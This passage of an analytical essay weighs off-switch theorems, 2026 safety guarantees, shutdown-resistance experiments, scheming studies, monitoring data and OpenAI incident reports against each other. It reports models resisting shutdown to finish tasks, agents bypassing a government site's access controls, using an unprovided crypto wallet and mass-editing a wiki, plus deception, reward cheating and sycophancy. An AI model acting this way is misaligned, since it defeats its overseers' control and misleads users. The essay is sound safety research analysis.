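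If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 3 − 5e, so the robot does better by acting when e exceeds 0.4. This threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes surer that its action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 40% |
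| 90% | 5 | 5.4 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 5.9 | 5.94 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version of the last row, that a robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only if the person is perfectly rational. They think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a model where the person first communicates a preference. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is not, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and the first row of the table shows that uncertainty is not enough by itself.

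The game also involves only one decision, and asking carries no penalty. With the original numbers and a person who never errs, the robot would stop asking if a question reduced the payoff by more than 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

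### Changing the assumptions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward and learns about that reward from what the person does. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to people, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers get a sign wrong, and the robot mistakes the −50 for +54.

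A robot with this error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so no instruction can persuade it to stop. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average value. Even if every other case had the maximum value of 2, the average would be −0.6, and people would have been better off not building the robot. The earlier theorem still holds, because it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what people might value. Carey's robot is uncertain about people's values but certain of the formula that contains the error.

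If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, people can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe alternative and then for shutdown. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which they can give that instruction, if it can. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Deference can also fail when the programmers have made no mistake. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if the assistant is sure to hear her answer correctly. If it mishears her with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate of just over 1.2% would make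 it book without asking.

Neth also objects that an agent may not value information the way the theorem requires. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game scores a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting it. Acting at once then scores −1.5 and switching off scores 0. If the person errs a quarter of the time, deferring scores about −0.1, so the robot switches itself off without asking. Yet if it had asked and the person had approved, it would have scored the action at about 1.6 and gone ahead. A robot that maximized expected utility would have deferred, with an expected utility of 1.75.

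This cautious robot doesn't defer, but it does no harm either, so the theorem can fail without making the robot unsafe. Neth adds that exact probabilistic updating is too hard to compute in general, and that an agent with any doubt about its own updating can sometimes have good reason to refuse free information. An agent that refuses information because it prefers its own plan would be more worrying than one that refuses it and stops.

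*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) assumes a rational person and a correct goal, but lets each side know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

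| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the code. On the old system the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses it. On the new system it is worth 2 on average, so the person allows it, and the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code at once and waits only with new-system code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person is perfectly rational.

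If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, they would average 2 and it could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. They also found cases in which a better-informed person, or a limited channel for messages, makes the optimal assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) also needs substantial assumptions to prove that an agent of this kind shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. Among other things, the agent must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

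The file-deleting assistant bypasses the person for the person's benefit, whereas Carey's faulty robot does so with disastrous results. Someone watching either system ignore its off switch might not be able to tell which kind it was. That is a good reason to want the switch to work in both, even though a working switch would lower the average payoff by 0.75 in the file-deletion game.

### Two guarantees from 2026

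More recent proposals rely less on a person's judgement at the moment of shutdown. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid creating an agent. Their system estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed collection of data. Most text enters that collection as a record that somebody made a claim, so the system is trained to explain what people say rather than imitate it. Training doesn't reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it. A guardrail withholds any answer that the system estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

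A predictor is dangerous, in their sense, if it would still raise the risk of that harm above a chosen limit with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers depart from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that

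probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. If C is instead a million, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The proof is a short averaging argument, so the result is only as good as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small by considering harms that require many mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 people only if the guardrail misjudged 100 conversational turns with each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. If a single misconception about mental health caused all 10,000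 mistakes, the share would be one in 100.

They argue that C is small because training gives no direct signal in favour of harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident. They acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search could refute the claim that R is small, but finding none could not establish it. The guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse, ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

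Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, ask what developers can learn by testing a finished system. They replace the single objective with a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test cases and limit on acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another might cover collisions in rare emergencies. A car that fails the emergency requirement can't make up for it by driving more smoothly on an empty road.

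Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want to catch any system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of the requirements. One of the paper's theorems shows that if they draw 600 requirements at random and test the system on 35 fresh cases of each, such a system has at most a 5% chance of passing all 600. To lower the threshold from 1% to one in a million, they would need to draw about six million requirements.

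This guarantee is useful because it makes no assumptions about the system's goals or how it works. But the developers must finish the system before drawing the requirements, and the result covers only the population they drew from. If nobody thought to include a requirement about shutdown, passing every test would not be evidence about shutdown.

Another theorem in the paper covers a procedure in which developers train a model, give more weight to the requirements it handles badly, and train again. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it is used. The theorem guarantees that this mixture meets every training requirement on average, if some available model meets them all with a margin and each round of training comes close enough to the best result for its weights. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 95% confidence,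 the proof requires about 31,700 rounds. A sceptic who doubts that any model could meet all the requirements has no reason to accept the theorem's premise. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones.

### The symmetry argument

Since there are formal results on both sides, one could argue that they should cancel out. People cite the coffee robot, an imaginary agent in a tiny invented world, as evidence that real AI systems are dangerous. The robot in the off-switch game is no more imaginary, and its world is no less realistic. So if a model of misbehaviour is evidence of danger, a model of safe behaviour is equally evidence of safety, and anyone who counts one should count the other.

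This symmetry argument is right about what each kind of proof refutes. The coffee robot refutes the claim that a machine without a survival instinct can never have a reason to resist shutdown. The off-switch game refutes the claim that every machine with a goal must have such a reason. Russell could therefore publish both results without contradicting himself. Similarly, Michael Cohen argued that advanced agents would tamper with their rewards, and he also co-authored the paper about the predictor with Bengio.

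Anyone who dismisses the off-switch game merely because it is unrealistic should dismiss the coffee robot for the same reason. Thorstad notes that theorists have used formal results to argue both that shutdown will be hard to secure and that it won't be. He finds that the pessimistic results need substantial extra premises, and Carey, Neth and Garber have shown that the optimistic ones do too.

The word "equally" is harder to defend. As Grüne-Yanoff noted, people learn nothing from a model of a possibility they already accept, so a proof that a pocket calculator can be switched off would provide no evidence. The off-switch game is more interesting because its robot is useful and accepts shutdown as a result of pursuing its goal.

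The two models do not cancel out, and averaging them would discard useful information, because they describe different conditions. The coffee robot is the better guide to a system that pursues a fixed goal and treats being switched off as an accident, while the off-switch game is better for a system that treats a request to stop as evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. A developer can try to find out which model fits a particular system better.

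### Possible asymmetries

Even so, one possible reason to give results about danger more weight is that a safety guarantee has to cover every case, so a single failure breaks it. But a single counterexample disproves any universal claim, including the claim that AI systems will always resist shutdown. Carey's example shows that agents uncertain about human values don't always defer, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system contains a sign error.

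The point is stronger when a single failure would be irreversible, since rare failures add up at large scale, as Großmann argued. If 10,000 systems each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Testing 600 requirements would be far from enough to detect a risk that small.

But a guarantee doesn't have to cover every kind of failure. Thorstad defines the problem more narrowly, as designing competent agents that, when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, shut down on request and don't try to prevent the request. A model that ignored a shutdown notice to finish some maths problems would not violate this requirement. Some harms also require many failures in a row, as in the chatbot example. The asymmetry is therefore strong for disasters that a single mistake could cause, but much weaker for harms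 that people could notice and stop.

Another possible asymmetry is that someone has to find a safe design, train a system that matches it, and choose it over rivals that may be cheaper or more capable. But dangerous systems need the right training too. To behave like the coffee robot, a system would have to learn a goal, look far enough ahead, and be able to interfere with its shutdown. The asymmetry exists only if ordinary training tends to produce that combination without anyone intending it.

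Counting possibilities doesn't settle how a trained system will behave. Krakovna and Kramar count the goals compatible with an agent's training and infer that the agent would probably avoid shutdown. Bengio and colleagues count predictors and infer that dangerous ones are rare. Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's premise that training leaves behaviour in new situations unconstrained. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and he argues that current models similarly apply what they have learned about theft to new cases.

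That objection is persuasive, but it also applies to optimistic counts. If training does not choose randomly among the compatible goals, it may not choose randomly among the possible predictors either. Bengio and colleagues allow for this with the factor C, which is an advantage of their theorem, but they have not measured C. Both arguments therefore need evidence about what training does.

The off-switch game gives mixed evidence about whether competition would favour robots that defer to humans. When the robot is unsure whether its action is good, deferring raises the average value from 1 to 3, so a company would want a robot that defers. When the robot is 99% sure, deferring adds only 0.04, and the company would save money by removing this step if it took even a little of an employee's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers can strengthen the incentive to defer by exaggerating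 the robot's uncertainty, but this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be efficient.

Thorstad calls performance lost to safety measures a safety tax, and he thinks the tax would be high for Thornley's proposal to remove an agent's preferences about when it shuts down. Where the tax is high, competition is a reason to expect fewer safe systems than the proofs might suggest. But customers also dislike products that ignore their instructions, so competition favours some kinds of safety. The asymmetry is therefore plausible for safeguards that greatly reduce performance to prevent rare disasters, but doubtful for everyday obedience. Its size depends on how much performance the safeguards sacrifice, which we cannot learn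 from the coffee robot or the off-switch game.

Finally, one of the two possible errors may do far more harm than the other. In Carey's example, the 5% of cases that end in disaster outweigh everything the robot achieves in the other 95%. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system would do 1,000 units of harm and holding back a safe one would do 10. It is then better to hold a system back if its probability of being dangerous is above about 1%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% should hold the system back, even though they think it is very likely safe.

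The difference in losses affects what this person should do, but it is no reason to change the 5%. Treating the coffee robot as stronger evidence because disasters cause large losses would count those losses twice, once in the probability and again in the decision. False alarms can cause large losses too. If holding back a safe system meant a loss of 100, perhaps because the system would have sped up medical research, the threshold would rise to about 9% and the same person should release it. Unequal losses are a good reason to investigate a possible danger before a possible safeguard. But deciding whether to release the system requires a probability to compare with the threshold, and neither model provides one.

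## From possible to frequent

A proof that misbehaviour is possible usually changes estimates of how often it happens less than one might expect. Suppose a reader gives some probability to the claim that trained systems can never resist shutdown to finish a task, and expects that if they can, they will do it in 1% of runs. The reader then learns only that it can happen.

| Probability given to "this cannot happen" | Expected rate before | Expected rate after | Multiplied by |
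|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98% | 1% | 1.02 |
| 30% | 0.7% | 1% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

The multiplier is 1 divided by the reader's prior probability that the thing can happen. A proof therefore makes a large difference only to a reader who was nearly sure it was impossible.

Even these figures overstate the effect of a proof about an idealized agent. Suppose the reader assigns 30% to resistance being impossible, 20 points because a machine without a survival instinct seems to have no reason to resist and 10 because training may never give a system a lasting goal. Russell's coffee robot removes only the 20 points. The probability that resistance can happen then rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the expected rate rises by a factor of 1.25. A proof could also change the 1%, for example by showing that resistance needs fewer conditions than the reader had assumed, but the reader would then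 need some idea of how often real systems meet those conditions.

### The missing factors

Suppose the kind of resistance Russell describes requires that a system has learned a suitable goal, that someone tries to stop it before it has finished, and that it acts on the incentive to resist. If one trained system in ten has such a goal, someone interrupts one run in 1,000, and the system resists in half of the runs that meet both conditions, the average rate is one in 20,000 runs. If the first two guesses are each ten times too high, the rate is one in two million. The proof shows only that the product of these probabilities need not be zero. Systems may also resist for other reasons, such as a misread instruction, and those cases add to the total.

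The first factor requires a probability distribution over what training produces. Krakovna and Kramar assumed a uniform one, and the power-seeking theorems count reward functions without supplying one. Bengio and colleagues reason about this distribution directly but have not measured it. They also judge danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the training data, so their bound on dangerous predictors could miss a hazard that barely appears in the data.

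Developers could estimate the distribution by training the same kind of system many times, but that is expensive. A company that trains one flagship model has a sample of one. Running that model a million times can give a precise rate for it but little evidence about the next model.

### The shutdown tests

Experiments on trained models avoid some of these problems because nobody has to assume that the system resembles an MDP. But many are existence proofs too, because researchers look for a scenario in which a model misbehaves and show that one exists. Schlatter and colleagues go further by reporting rates for many models and several wordings.

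Thorstad describes an experiment in which thirteen models had to fetch maths problems one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model was told that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

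*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, used a similar environment but a stricter measure. It counted a model as compliant only if the model immediately made the call that would shut it down. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
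| User warns that a shutdown message may come and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| User adds that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

A strong survival drive should have shown up when the model faced deletion or had no work left to protect, so the last two rows are evidence against one. In the 16% of runs where the model disobeyed the simple warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

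A commenter on the post objected that the model may still see that avoiding shutdown helps with its goals, but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers answered that the results fit a narrow version of this, in which a model protects the task it has just received, and provide little evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. So both accept something like Russell's mechanism for this environment. They disagree about how far it extends, and more runs of the same prompts can't settle that disagreement.

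Each percentage describes one model in one environment with one wording, so none is a rate of shutdown resistance in ordinary use. Suppose that, among users who interrupt Gemini during a task like this, 1% write instructions like those in the first row, 9% like the second and 90% like the third. The model would fail to comply about 2.4% of the time. If the shares were 50%, 40% and 10%, it would fail about 53% of the time. The tests measured the rate for each wording, but someone would have to study users to find the shares.

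Thorstad argues that the problem in the original tests is largely Grok 4, and that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair if users normally tell their agents to accept shutdown. If they normally say nothing about it, the 88% to 95% figures are the relevant ones for the three most capable models. It is harder to answer his other objections, that the task involved no serious harm and that a single task is a weak basis for predictions about others.

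### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers collected examples like this without asking how often they would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

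Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar faults in studies of scheming. Many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions or a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in language that implies that models have intentions. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.

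Some researchers reply that they only set out to show what a model can do. In one study, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip under pressure and then hid this from its manager. Summerfield and colleagues quote the study's caveat that it draws no conclusions about likelihood and should be treated "as an existence proof". People worried about worst cases can reasonably want to know that such behaviour is possible before anyone has measured how often it happens.

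Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can highlight risks, but insist that a behaviour must be replicable before anyone can judge the risk. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. Nobody can tell from one such call whether the player is cheating or mistaken.

The reply succeeds for a narrow claim. One transcript is enough to prove that a model can produce a deceptive message, just as one MDP was enough for Russell. The transcript doesn't prove that a model can scheme, because that is a claim about why the model produced the message. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, yet many tests in which a model has to choose between finishing its task and shutting down have the same structure. An existence claim about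 motives therefore needs control conditions too. The DeepMind tests included one, a version in which the task was already finished.

How hard the researchers searched also matters. If they found blackmail in the second scenario they tried, it is probably fairly easy to elicit. If they tried 10,000 scenarios and published the one that worked, they have still proved that blackmail can occur, but readers should expect it to be far rarer.

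### Incidents without a denominator

When a company reports misbehaviour from its own operations, critics cannot object that researchers built a scenario to produce it. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something during a test with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

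These reports prove that the behaviour occurs, which the coffee robot example could not. But we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing the total number of runs. Nineteen incidents would be about one in 1,000 if OpenAI's agents had made 20,000 comparable runs, but about one in a million if they had made 20 million.

The numerator is uncertain too. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, so there may be others that it has not found. It also left out at least one that it knew about. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company's agents took over a German coding wiki, and it did not disclose this because the case resembled others it had already shared. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there, which could count as one incident or as thousands. Another list,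 *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

Incident reports can still provide evidence about a theorem's premises. In the hospital case, OpenAI's automated grader didn't consistently flag the model's behaviour as a problem. Forlini also quotes an essay in which Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating whenever the scoring program failed to notice it. If he is right, some real training rewards the wrong behaviour, as theorems about proxy rewards assume. This makes the mechanism a more credible explanation, though the number of affected training runs is still unknown.

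### What a clean record allows

A record with no failures can also mislead. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 10,000 representative, independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures.

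Gemini's 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million interruptions. Google DeepMind also ran 500 trials each on o3 and o4-mini without a failure, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6% for each model. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might contain failures and that resistance could return in a modified environment. The formula does not cover a modified environment, because trials of one wording are not representative of others.

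The trials may also not be independent. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, the developers effectively have 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%. Similarly, if a developer trained ten models separately and none resisted shutdown, up to 26% of models trained that way might resist it, however many times the developer tested each one.

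Large-scale monitoring can show how often a problem occurs, because it can count both the problem cases and the total runs. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. The most common problems, such as deception and getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic, though 1% of ten million runs is still 100,000. The monitor found no sabotage.

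For sabotage, ten million clean runs would give an upper limit on the rate of 3 in ten million if the monitor caught every case. If it caught one case in ten, the limit would be 3 in a million. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported, but that doesn't show how many cases both missed.

Despite these limits, a clean record can move an estimate much further than a possibility proof can. Suppose the reader whose expected rate rose from 0.7% to 1% thinks the true rate is either 2% or one in 100,000, with equal odds. After 500 clean and representative runs, the expected rate falls to about one in 90,000, because a true rate of 2% would have only about a one in 24,000 chance of producing that record.

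### "Epistemic Traps"

The observed rate of a behaviour may not hold when conditions change, so researchers also want to know why the behaviour happens. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) claim to explain several common failures in *Epistemic Traps*. They start from a theorem about agents with a mistaken picture of the world, test its predictions on six families of language models, and conclude that the failures are "structural necessities".

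The main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or disapproves. The agent wrongly assumes that the two chances of approval add up to 100%, so it takes approval of one action as evidence against the other. Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that correction would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that knew both chances would correct the user.

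If both approval rates are below one half, the agent never settles. For example, if users approve of agreement 30% of the time and correction 40% of the time, an agent that agrees infers that correction would get 70% approval, so it switches. It then infers that agreement would get 60%, and it switches back. The agent reliably settles on honesty only if users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

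To test this, Xu and colleagues asked models to respond to false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, and rewarded correction and agreement with set probabilities. They tested 100 combinations of these probabilities, with 50 steps per run, and showed the model its last ten choices and scores. The results fit the predicted pattern. Models mostly corrected the user where the theorem predicts honesty and mostly agreed where it predicts sycophancy. Their behavior varied from run to run when both probabilities were high, and they switched between the two responses most often when both were low.

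These data count against an agent that knows the true chances and always picks the better action, the only alternative Xu and colleagues consider in detail. But a much simpler rule, related to win-stay, lose-shift, produces the same four patterns. A model following this rule repeats its last action if that action has earned approval at least half the time, and otherwise tries the other one. It needs no belief about how the two chances are related. The system prompt also told the models to maximize a user satisfaction score and to look at the history to see what gets rewarded, so they may simply have been following instructions.

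Carefully chosen histories could separate these explanations. In both rows below, the model's latest action was to agree.

| Last ten steps | Agent in the theorem | Agent that compares the two approval rates | Agent that repeats what works at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agreements, 6 approved; 2 corrections, both approved | Agrees | Corrects | Agrees |
| 6 agreements, 4 approved; 4 corrections, all approved | Corrects | Corrects | Agrees |

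The agent in the theorem counts approved agreements and disapproved corrections as evidence for agreeing. That gives it six points out of ten in the first row and four in the second.

A second experiment on deception is weaker evidence. A model could report a security flaw for 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points at the risk of losing 100. Exploiting earns more on average than reporting only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The theorem predicts that an agent that cannot believe the risk is above that level will keep exploiting the flaw no matter how often it gets caught. To create such an agent, Xu and colleagues told the model that it estimated the risk at less than 10% and should "rarely update this belief, even after failures". It went on exploiting the flaw almost every time, even when it was certain to get caught. Models that had been told the risk was above 90% and that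 safety was their highest priority almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk.

We would expect both results from any model that follows instructions. Summerfield and colleagues raise this objection to a study in which models gave wrong answers after being told to. The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model act as if it had a fixed belief. It provides no evidence that ordinary training creates such a belief, which an explanation of real deception would have to assume.

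*Epistemic Traps* therefore offers a possible explanation of sycophancy, along with evidence that models can behave as the theorem predicts in an artificial setting. Its more than 1.5 million interactions don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the experimenters chose the chances of approval. Honesty is the only stable outcome in a quarter of their grid, but nothing suggests that a quarter of real conversations fall there. Estimating the real share would require measuring how often people approve when a model agrees with their mistakes and when it corrects them. A developer with access to user ratings could start measuring this now, whereas the first direct test of Akerlof's model on vehicles came twelve years after the model was published.
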